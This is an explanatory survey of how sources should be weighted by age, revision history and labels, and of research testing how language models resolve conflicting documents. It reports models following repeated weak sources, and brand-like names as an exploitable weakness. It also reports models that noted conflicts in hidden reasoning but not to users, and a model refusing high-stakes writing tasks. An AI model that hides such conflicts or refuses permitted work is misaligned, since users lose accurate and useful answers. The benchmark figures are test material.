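The simplest model of aging gives each fact a fixed chance of changing in any year. The share of such facts that still hold is then the yearly chance of staying the same, multiplied by itself once for each year:

share still true = (1 − yearly chance of change)^years

If 10 percent of the facts that still hold change each year, about 59 percent of the original facts hold after five years (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Half have changed after about six and a half years.

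The rate at which facts go out of date matters far more than the date on the document. If 1 percent go out of date each year, 95 percent still hold after five years, compared with only 8 percent if the rate is 40 percent a year. A reader who applied the same rate to melting points and the names of prime ministers would distrust old facts that are still correct and trust others that are outdated.

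An average rate of change can mislead a reader about how many facts in a collection still hold, and which ones. Suppose half the facts never change and the other half change at 20 percent a year. In the first year, 10 percent of the collection goes out of date. A reader who assumed that rate would continue would expect 35 percent of the collection to hold after ten years, but 55 percent would. The reader would also be wrong about each half, since all of the stable facts would still hold but only 11 percent of the changeable ones would.

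An AI system can combine a claim's reliability and age by multiplying the chance that the claim was right when written by the chance that the facts have not changed since.

| | Changes 10% a year | Changes 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Source right 95% of the time, five years old | 56% | 90% |
| Source right 70% of the time, one year old | 63% | 69% |

For the faster-changing fact, the newer source is the better choice even though it is less careful. At that rate of change, the careful source loses its advantage once it is about three years older than the newer one. The careful source keeps its advantage for decades when used for the slowly changing fact.

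A constant rate of change is a poor model for facts that change on a schedule. A tax rate may be certain until the end of the financial year and doubtful the day after, so a stated end date is more useful than any estimate based on the document's age. Facts about a past period, such as the number of people employed in March 2019, never change, although official estimates of them may.

### Whether to adjust a provisional figure

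A reader who has only the first estimate of a figure may be able to predict how it will be revised. Suppose a statistics office first reports quarterly growth of 1.5 percent in a country where growth averages 0.5 percent. Economists call the two extreme possibilities noise and news. *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements* (Faust, Rogers and Wright, 2000) traces the terms to work by Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro in 1984 and to a later paper by Mankiw and Shapiro.

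If revisions remove noise, the first figure is the true value plus a measurement error, perhaps from an unrepresentative sample of companies. An unusually high first figure then probably contains an upward error, so the reader should expect a downward revision. The best adjustment again uses inverse-variance weighting, with normal growth as the second estimate. If true growth varies around 0.5 percent as much as the measurement error varies around zero, the two estimates get equal weight, and the reader should adjust a first figure of 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent.

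If revisions bring news, the office made the best use of what it knew when it published the first figure. The revision will come from information that arrives later, so nothing in the first figure predicts its direction. The reader's best estimate is still 1.5 percent, but with a wider margin based on the size of past revisions.

Past data can show whether revisions remove errors (noise) or add new information (news). Revisions that remove noise correlate with the first figure and make the estimates less variable. Revisions that add news don't correlate with the first figure, and they make later estimates vary more than early ones, because a good forecast varies less than what it predicts.

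Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, applied these tests to US gross national product, a measure of total output, from late 1975 to 1982. The revisions looked like news, and they were large. The revision to real growth between the estimate published 15 days after a quarter and the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. When the early estimate showed no growth, the final figure had an 18 percent chance of exceeding 2 percent.

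Preliminary figures for the US money stock behaved like noise instead. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference may come from how the agencies worked. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis met to evaluate and adjust the output estimates before release. The Federal Reserve both measured the money stock and tried to control it, so it may have been reluctant to apply its own judgment to the figures.

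A code P for "provisional" would be equally appropriate in both cases, and the same is true across countries. Faust and colleagues compared first and later growth figures for the G7 economies, using data from as early as 1965 to 1997. For each country, they fitted an equation that predicts the revision from the first figure. They then tested whether correcting the first figure by the predicted revision would have helped at the time, using only earlier data.

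| | United Kingdom | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected revision per extra point of first-reported growth | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Best estimate after a first figure of 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Average squared error of the first figures | 1.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Average squared error after adjustment | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The adjustment roughly halved the squared error in the United Kingdom and slightly increased it in the United States. A reader who saw "2.0 percent, provisional" would need to know the country to decide whether to answer 1.4 or 2.0.

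These results are old, and Faust and colleagues caution that agencies keep changing their methods, so past predictability may not last. The American case is also unsettled, because Aruoba found in *Data Revisions Are Not Well-Behaved* that revisions to major US economic variables were predictable and did not average zero, and that professional forecasters ignored this.

In *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026) studied US payroll figures, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects once a year against a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance records. Over 2010 to 2025, earlier corrections helped predict later ones, although the relationship was weaker in recent years. A reader with the revision history could therefore improve somewhat on the published figure.

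### When a label is wrong

So far the labels have been correct. Now suppose that two figures conflict, exactly one is right, and a label marks one of them as reviewed. Sometimes the label is on the wrong figure. A reader who always follows the label is wrong exactly as often as the label is, while a reader who ignores it is wrong as often as the reader's own judgment. Following the label is therefore better when

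label's error rate < 1 − reader's own accuracy

A reader who picks the right figure 60 percent of the time gains from any label that is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. For a reader who is right 90 percent of the time, the limit is 10 percent. If both readers always followed a label that was wrong 20 percent of the time, it would help the weaker reader and harm the stronger one.

Kawada and Kellis found this pattern when tools and other outside sources proposed answers to language models. The same evidence could improve weaker models and harm stronger ones. Performance also fell more steeply when the source made mistakes the model was already inclined to make than when the source made random mistakes at the same rate.

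An ideal reader combines the label with the strength of the evidence on each question, which works better than always following the label or ignoring it. Suppose the reader is 95 percent sure on half of all questions and 55 percent sure on the rest, and is right at those rates. The label is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of question.

| Strategy | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Ignore the label | 75% |
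| Always follow the label | 80% |
| Follow it only when unsure | 87.5% |

A label can therefore be useful even when it is wrong too often to follow. With two possible answers, it is worthless only if it is wrong 50 percent of the time, which makes it no better than a coin toss. If it were wrong 80 percent of the time, the reader could benefit by choosing the other answer. Li and colleagues report the same idea from truth discovery, where a method can give a very bad source a negative weight. This works only if the reader knows that the label is usually wrong, and it helps less when there are many possible answers, because ruling out one leaves the rest.

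### When a label is missing

A missing label is evidence too, if good sources usually carry one. Imagine a collection in which half the figures are good. A seal marks 90 percent of the good figures and 20 percent of the poor ones. Among figures without a seal, the odds of a good one are the share of good figures that lack it divided by the share of poor figures that lack it:

odds that an unlabeled figure is good = 10% ÷ 80% = 1 to 8

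If a figure lacks the seal, the probability that it is good falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. If the seal marked only 30 percent of good figures, its absence would lower the probability only to 47 percent.

The reader also has to consider how labels get lost. If software drops half of all seals when it copies tables, 55 percent of good figures and 90 percent of poor ones arrive without a seal. A figure without a seal then has a 38 percent chance of being good. A reader who didn't know about the faulty software would still assume an 11 percent chance and reject many good figures.

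When an agency marks poor figures with warnings, readers can infer that a figure without one is more likely to be sound. Suppose 10 percent of figures are poor, and the agency puts a warning on nine out of ten of those and on none of the others. A figure without a warning then has only about a 1 percent chance of being poor. If software drops half the warnings, that chance rises to almost 6 percent, and readers can't tell from the table that it has changed.

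## Experiments in which sources of unequal quality disagree

Researchers test whether a model weighs its sources by giving it contradictory claims and recording which one it repeats. The early experiments gave the model a document that contradicted its stored knowledge and did not vary who had written it. More recent ones give the model two documents that contradict each other and change only the source named on each.

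### Documents against stored knowledge

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They then counted how often a model that had answered correctly from the original passage kept its old answer:

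memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

A model that answers Germany 30 times, Taiwan 60 times and something else 10 times has a ratio of 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or one third. Models trained on a general set of questions went back to the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, while those trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75 percent of the time. The ratio rose with model size across four versions of the language model T5. Longpre and colleagues treated going back to the original answer as a fault, because a model that ignores its documents can't take account of facts that have changed.

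Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that such altered passages are too easy to recognize as false. If a passage says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, the monument still points to the original answer. They therefore had ChatGPT write a complete, fluent passage in support of each false answer, and tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. When the models were given only this passage, they readily accepted the false answer. When they were also given a passage that supported their stored answer, they tended to keep that answer, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. But an ideal reader would also lean toward a stored answer when two equally good documents disagree, so leaning that way doesn't by itself show a bias.

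*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether a model can tell when a document is right and when its own answer is, which neither experiment above did. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and gave each model both correct and altered documents.

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
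|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore reject more wrong documents without also rejecting more correct ones.

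The models were less likely to accept values that were far from the truth. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 milligrams, and GPT-4o answered 20 without a document. It switched to 45 when the document listed that dose, but still answered 20 when the document listed 300. Rejecting implausible values protects against absurd errors but helps little with provisional statistics or outdated doses, which usually look plausible.

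Work from 2026 shows how much these results depend on the way researchers pose the question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each model saw a one-sentence false statement, either immediately or after giving its own answer. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the models which source to use.

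| Model | False statement shown at once | Shown after the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

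The percentages show how often each model followed the false statement. Some of this deference is reasonable, because the models often didn't know the answer. Even GPT-5.5, the best of them, answered only 62 percent of the questions correctly without any document. But when GPT-5.5 saw the false statement before answering, it followed it just as often for the most popular third of the subjects, where its stored knowledge should have been strongest, as for less popular ones. When it saw the statement after giving its own answer, it followed it 95 percent of the time for the least popular third and 71 percent for the most popular.

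The last column suggests that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini follow documents by default and can stop when told to. The instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. Following such an instruction falls well short of weighing sources, because a model told to distrust the document would reject good documents along with bad ones.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated an earlier experiment on 31 models whose parameters anyone can download. They confirmed that larger models rely more on stored knowledge, as Longpre and colleagues had found, and that every model is more likely to follow a document if it is coherent, as Xie and colleagues had suggested. But small changes in wording could outweigh both effects. Replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers drawn from stored knowledge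 by as much as 95 percentage points in one model. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

Artificial conflicts may also give a misleading picture of everyday use. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture by Augenstein (2025), describes a comparison between invented conflicts and real documents collected for checking claims. The invented conflicts exaggerated how often models reject a document. Whether a document referred to outside sources made little difference, but models made more use of pages from fact-checking sites. Augenstein thinks this is probably because those pages are direct and assertive. If so, a confident but unchecked page could have the same advantage.

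### Source labels on invented facts

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolated the effect of a source's name by inventing both the facts and the sources. The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions that contradicted each other on one point. Because the entities were fictional, neither description was correct, and a model couldn't use facts from its training to choose between them.

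The sources fell into four types. Government agencies had names such as "Civil Registry" followed by an invented place. Newspaper names followed common American patterns, such as "The … Herald". Social media users had random usernames like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had common American first and last names.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw the two descriptions as tables, followed by a question and two possible answers, A and B. Instead of having the model write an answer, the researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter. They did this with and without source labels:

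source preference = probability of A with labels − probability of A without labels

Suppose that when neither answer has a source label, a model gives A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.36, with the rest going to other words. The researchers rescale the two to add up to one, so A gets 0.44 ÷ 0.80 = 0.55. They then attribute A to a civil registry and B to a social media user, and A's rescaled probability rises to 0.75. The source preference is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points in favor of the registry.

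The labels wouldn't change the model's answer in this example, because A was already ahead. A smaller shift, from 0.45 to 0.55, would change it. The measure therefore shows how strongly labels influence a model, not how many answers they change. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first table wouldn't be mistaken for a source preference.

All 13 models preferred a claim with any kind of source to one marked "No source available." Eleven preferred both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (private individuals and social media users). The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. Each model's preferences were also consistent. A model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals always preferred government to individuals.

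Differences between sources of the same type also mattered. All the models tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

A model can rank sources consistently and still have only weak preferences between them. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government label added 29.6 points against no source but only 3.4 points against a social media user, so most of the benefit came from having a label at all. By the odds calculation described earlier, a reader who knew that one source was right 95 percent of the time and the other 70 percent would favor the better source by 89 to 11, a shift of 39 points from an even split. An invented registry has no known accuracy, but if the gap in accuracy between it and a social media user were similar, this model would be giving the registry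 far too little extra weight.

Schuster and colleagues then added a third option, "Can't be answered." This was the best answer when the tables had no source labels, since nothing favored either table. But seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4 percent, with or without labels. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50 percent when the tables had no labels.

Labelling the sources lowered the probability of abstaining in Qwen2.5 32B from 59.4 to 45.8 percent, as expected if a label gives the model a reason to choose, but raised it in Qwen2.5 14B from 46.2 to 55.9 percent. The ranking of sources hardly changed when models could abstain, so the ranking wasn't simply a result of forcing them to choose.

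The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' behavior in 195 cases (15 contrasts between sources in each of the 13 models). The stated preference was in the same direction as the behavior but significantly stronger in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38. Models' answers about which sources they trust therefore don't reliably predict how they will use those sources, and usually overstate their preferences.

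The results may not carry over to everyday use, because the models did no step-by-step reasoning and wrote no text, and the tables removed any clues that writing style might give. Schuster and colleagues warn that other ways of testing could produce different results.

### Repeating a weak source

The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a contradictory claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The average shift is the change in source preference compared with a single table on each side.

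| Social media evidence | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.90 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.17 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 points |

The number of times a claim appeared influenced the models much more than the number of users behind it, although an ideal reader would count the users and ignore the copies. All 13 models preferred the claim to the government's version when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from one user. When it appeared once with two names attached, they preferred the government's version.

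When two claims contradicted each other, most models preferred one that appeared twice without a source to one that appeared once with a source. People have a similar weakness. They tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

Schuster and colleagues tried to correct this by instructing the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction moved the models back toward their original preferences, and helped more against one user's repeated table than against tables from two users. In most cases, it didn't restore the original order. Further training worked much better in the one small model they tried it on.

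This weakness matters for retrieval systems, which often find several copies of the same text. A developer could have deleted the duplicate table in this experiment, but reworded copies are harder to detect.

### Real names and credentials

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral, using real newspapers, journals and online shops as sources. In a typical trial, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning, each attributed to a different outlet, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about half the time.

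Several models, especially the larger ones, had strong preferences, and these models tended to rank the sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train their models on much of the same web text. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences.

The models' preferences depended on the subject. When recommending papers for a seminar, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for health and medicine, but 19 percent for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97 percent of the time for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. A careful reader would also give a source different weight on different subjects.

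One exception was in papers on computational linguistics, where the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a specialist conference on machine translation.

The models were less consistent when Khan and colleagues removed the names and gave only credentials. They often responded differently to an outlet depending on whether its description gave its age or the equivalent founding year. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but leaned toward those with more followers when it chose between articles. The models did consistently favor journals with a higher h5-index, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

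The form of a source's name could also matter. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent of the time under its X handle. Khan and colleagues think the model may have failed to recognize the handle, though a careful reader might also trust a social media post somewhat less than a published article. They warn that someone could exploit such gaps by creating a name that resembles a trusted brand.

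To test whether source names matter when the articles differ, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that shows coverage from the political left, center and right side by side. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. Most models chose more articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the outlets' names than when the names were hidden. When the researchers swapped the names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted with the names, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

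An instruction not to favor any news source did little to reduce the skew, and sometimes increased it. Instructions worked better in another test, where models chose between sellers on Amazon. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent. When told to prioritize delivery time, it chose the fastest seller 69.3 percent of the time, up from 53.9 percent.

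One explanation is that the shopping instructions told the model which property to look for, while the news instruction only told it what to avoid. A developer who wants a model to prefer reviewed figures may therefore get better results by asking for them than by warning against bias toward famous institutions. Neither experiment tested this directly.

### Ignoring a bad source

Preferring the better of two sources is easier for AI systems than refusing to use a bad one. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested both in *The SMeL Test*, short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of various websites, and labeled each document with a web address. The reliable sources were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The less reliable ones were Reddit, the anonymous forum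 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling texts from an unknown source.

The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** The model sees one untrustworthy document that answers a question, along with irrelevant documents. It should reply "I don't know."
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different numbers. The model should give the reliable number.
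- **Writing a summary.** The two documents contain different facts about the same subject. The model should leave out the fact that appears only in the unreliable one.

In every task, the instructions told the model to evaluate the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. The table gives the error rates when the weak source was 4chan. The figures for contradictions and summaries are averages over the three reliable sources.

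| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.3% | 18.9% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 14.6% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 22.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 20.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 11.2% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 97.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini, reasoning | 98.2% | 2.8% | 17.0% |
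| o4-mini, reasoning | 95.8% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| o3, reasoning | 99.2% | 2.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 37.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at ignoring a dubious source, with error rates ranging from 37.3 percent with 4chan to 71.3 percent with fan fiction. Every other model was wrong 83 to 100 percent of the time, whichever untrustworthy source it saw. Gemini's results account for both the error rate of up to 70 percent reported for the best model in the paper's abstract and the rate of over 35 percent reported for all models in the main text.

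Ahdritz and Kleiman write that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did much better on all three tasks, but their results clearly support this only for contradictions. When a model had to ignore a single bad source, the reasoning models o3, o3-mini and o4-mini did about as badly as GPT-4o. In summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o on 11 of the 12 pairs of sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on summaries, but reasoning may not be the cause, since o3 is also a reasoning model.

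The low error rates on contradictions show that most models could use the difference in quality between a good source and 4chan when they had both. When they had only the bad source, they repeated what it said. The required format may be part of the problem, because the model had to write "nothing but the answer" or "I don't know." It could not give the number and add that it came from an anonymous forum, which would often be the most useful reply. The test therefore measures whether a model refuses to use a bad source, but not whether it would warn a reader about one.

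The summary task has a similar complication, because using the weaker source may not always be a mistake. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used information from Reddit in 57 to 67 percent of its summaries when Reddit was the weaker source. Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy, and a fact from Reddit that contradicts nothing else may be worth including with a note on its source, though using an invented detail from fan fiction is harder to defend.

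In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source" and should be used with caution. It then drafted a sentence about grants, and its final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable websites, then inserted a trivial contradiction, such as the color of a politician's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters version in 24 percent of cases, nearly always because it replied "I don't know" (22 percent of cases). When asked to explain one of these errors, it described the Reuters document as more trustworthy but still did not use it to answer.

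Ahdritz and Kleiman describe these failures as a gap between recognizing a bad source and acting on that judgment. Repeating fan fiction as fact misleads the reader, while declining to choose between Reuters and an unreliable website only withholds a useful answer.

Document order also affected some models. Llama models tended to rely on whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often relied more on the last one. Order didn't explain all the errors, but a system that always puts its best source in the same position could score well or badly because of that position rather than the source's quality.

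### Whether newer models report the conflict

Schuster and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Ahdritz and Kleiman all used models from 2025 or earlier. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B. They studied whether a model tells the user that a document contradicts the model's own knowledge, a question the other experiments largely left out.

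The researchers began with 150 difficult questions on health, psychology and economics, and kept the 86 that were suitable and that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The document came in three styles: casual (such as a social media post), encyclopedic, and formal (such as a scientific paper).

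In a multiple-choice test with the encyclopedia style, the models adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases. The test also included two older sets of conflicts. In one of these, the false claims were more obvious, and the models usually kept the right answer. Across all the sets, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict, although every prompt contained one. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often. The models were most likely to accept the false claim, and least likely to point it out, in psychology.

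Gemini and the two open models identified the conflict between sources substantially more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so a user would see a confident answer with no sign of the conflict. Claude, however, mentioned far more conflicts in its explanations than in its reasoning.

Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. This doesn't prove that mentioning it helped, since both could result from the model being surer of what it knew. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and adopted the wrong answer anyway, though the mention would at least give a reader a reason to check that answer.

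Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks, ranging from personal notes to an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. Whether correcting or refusing is better depends on the user. A correction is more useful to someone who needs a leaflet today, if it is clear enough to notice.

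Luo and colleagues expected a good model to be more cautious when a false claim came in a more formal document, because readers are more likely to act on such a document. Their standard also took the subject and the stakes into account, and no model fully met it. The standard makes sense here because the models already knew the right answer, and an official-looking error does more harm than a casual one. But if a model doesn't know the answer, a formal document may well deserve more trust than a social media post.

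The experiment did not set two named sources against each other, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5 ranks governments above social media users, or whether repetition still overturns that ranking in newer models.

### Whether models should defer to institutions

Researchers differ on whether a preference for institutions is good. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's scoring, a model passes only if it relies on sources such as encyclopedias and well-regarded newspapers. They reason that editors review what these sources publish, so the sources' factual claims are usually right. Schuster and colleagues also regard trust in institutions as generally good, but they describe the models' preferences without recommending any particular ranking. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

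A model has the strongest reason to defer to the more reliable source when it has no other evidence. If statistics offices are right more often than anonymous accounts, a reader who favors the statistics office will make fewer mistakes, even though the anonymous account will sometimes be correct. A model that gave every source equal weight would also be easy to manipulate, because it is much easier to create a hundred accounts than a statistics office.

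Critics can point out that, in the AllSides results, the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets affected which political perspectives a user would see, and that an instruction to be unbiased didn't remove the preference. A defender could reply that the models favored outlets with higher standards, and that those outlets happened not to be on the right. The swapped names can't settle this, because they show that the models relied on an outlet's name as well as the article, but not whether the name was a good guide to accuracy.

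Khan and colleagues warn that reliance on familiar names could reinforce the market power of established brands, and that organizations may start to manage how they appear in training data. A new journal with strict review would then be at a disadvantage until enough people had written about it. Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override a model's preferences. This would make the preferences more visible, but a user could also give more weight to an unreliable source.

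Schuster and colleagues also caution that interest groups can capture or lobby institutions, and that institutions often reproduce inequalities in the wider society. On some subjects, people from marginalized groups may be more credible than the official account, and a fixed ranking could give too little weight to what they say. An expert can also be more credible than a newspaper. In a 1951 study the researchers cite, Americans considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a more credible source on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would misjudge this case.

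Much of the disagreement is about how well a source's type predicts its accuracy on a given question, which these experiments can't measure. Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts, so neither source was right, and Khan and colleagues used paired articles with the same meaning. Both designs are good at detecting a preference because they remove every other reason to choose, but that also means they can't show whether the preference makes answers more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to use real claims that they could check later, from sources with known error rates, and compare each model's preference with the weight those error rates justify.

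## Benchmarks built from facts that change

Questions about real facts that change over time have right answers that researchers can check, unlike questions about invented facts. If a country gets a new prime minister in May, encyclopedia articles from April and June will name different people, and researchers know which article is current. They can collect thousands of such cases automatically and turn them into a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models.

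### How HoH works

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built such a benchmark from Wikipedia. They compared monthly copies of the encyclopedia from June to November 2024 in four steps:

1. A text-comparison program found 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed between one month and the next.
2. Simple rules removed spelling corrections, changed pronouns and other obvious rewording, which left 943,000 pairs.
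3. A small language model, trained on pairs that people had labeled, removed other edits that didn't change a fact. This left 134,000 pairs.
4. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question for each pair, with one answer from the old sentence and one from the new. Automatic checks then removed about a quarter of the results.

In one example from HoH, the June copy named Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, and the July copy named Lord Ashton of Hyde. The benchmark keeps both answers and the sentences that support them. It has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, including current and earlier versions of the articles.

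When people checked 500 of the questions, at least 98 percent passed each criterion. Even so, some of the changes are misleading. In one published example, the median income in Otago, New Zealand, rises from $30,000 to $39,100 in a month. Wikipedia's editors presumably replaced one census figure with the next, so the old answer is still right for its own year.

A right answer earns 1 point, an answer expressing uncertainty earns 0, and a wrong answer, which Ouyang and colleagues call "harmful", earns −1. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model with 60 percent right answers, 25 percent uncertain and 15 percent wrong scores 45.

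The prompt included today's date, a "Last Modified Time" for every document, and an instruction to use the most up-to-date information. With this metadata, a model that picked the newest passage on the subject would have done very well.

### What an outdated passage does to the answer

On a sample of 10,000 questions, with a search engine supplying the documents, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 40.0 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B 29.9 percent.

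To separate the models' mistakes from the search engine's, Ouyang and colleagues also chose the passages themselves. The table compares scores for sets of three passages, one of which is always the current passage. In the first column, the other two are on a similar subject but don't contain the answer. In the remaining columns, an outdated passage replaces one of those two.

| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage, most relevant first | Outdated passage, newest first | Outdated passage, oldest first |
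|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 6.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 88.4 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 68.3 |

One outdated passage lowered every model's score by more than 20 points when the most relevant passage came first. The drop depended heavily on the order of the passages. When the newest passage came first, Llama 3.1 70B lost only 9 points, while Qwen lost 66. Qwen did best when the newest passage came last. A model that went by the dates would have scored about the same in any order, so these models relied at least partly on position.

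Giving a model an outdated passage without the current one led to more wrong answers than giving it no documents. Llama 3.1 70B answered 29 percent of the questions incorrectly with no documents, and 83 percent with an outdated passage and an irrelevant one. Qwen's share of wrong answers rose from 2 to 71 percent.

This comparison exaggerates the danger of old documents, because HoH contains only questions whose answers changed. In everyday use, most facts in a document a few months old still hold, and a model that replied "Unsure" to every question about them would not help much. A careful reader would give the old answer with its date, but the prompt discouraged this by asking for as few words as possible.

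In another test, Ouyang and colleagues showed each model the passages and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was the most current. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 58.5 percent of the outdated answers, and Qwen 41.3 percent.

When Llama 3.1 70B accepted the current answer and rejected the outdated one, its own reply to the question was right 93 percent of the time. When it rejected both, its reply was wrong 36 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can recognize outdated information and still use it, but the evidence is weak because a model that rejects both answers hasn't told them apart.

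### Finding the current version

Some of the low scores on HoH came from the search results. When the search engine ignored dates, its top five results included an outdated document for 88 percent of questions and a current one for 87 percent. Favoring newer documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50 percent, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70 percent, presumably because newer documents on other subjects moved into the top five.

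Ouyang and colleagues tried a re-ranker, but it didn't solve the problem. With one search model, it raised the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 73 to 78 percent, but the share with an outdated passage also rose, from 55 to 57 percent. *FRESCO* (2026) describes a benchmark for re-ranking that combines dated facts from the database Wikidata with old versions of Wikipedia articles. Its passages include relevant ones that are outdated and current ones that don't answer the question, so a re-ranker has to consider both relevance and date to succeed.

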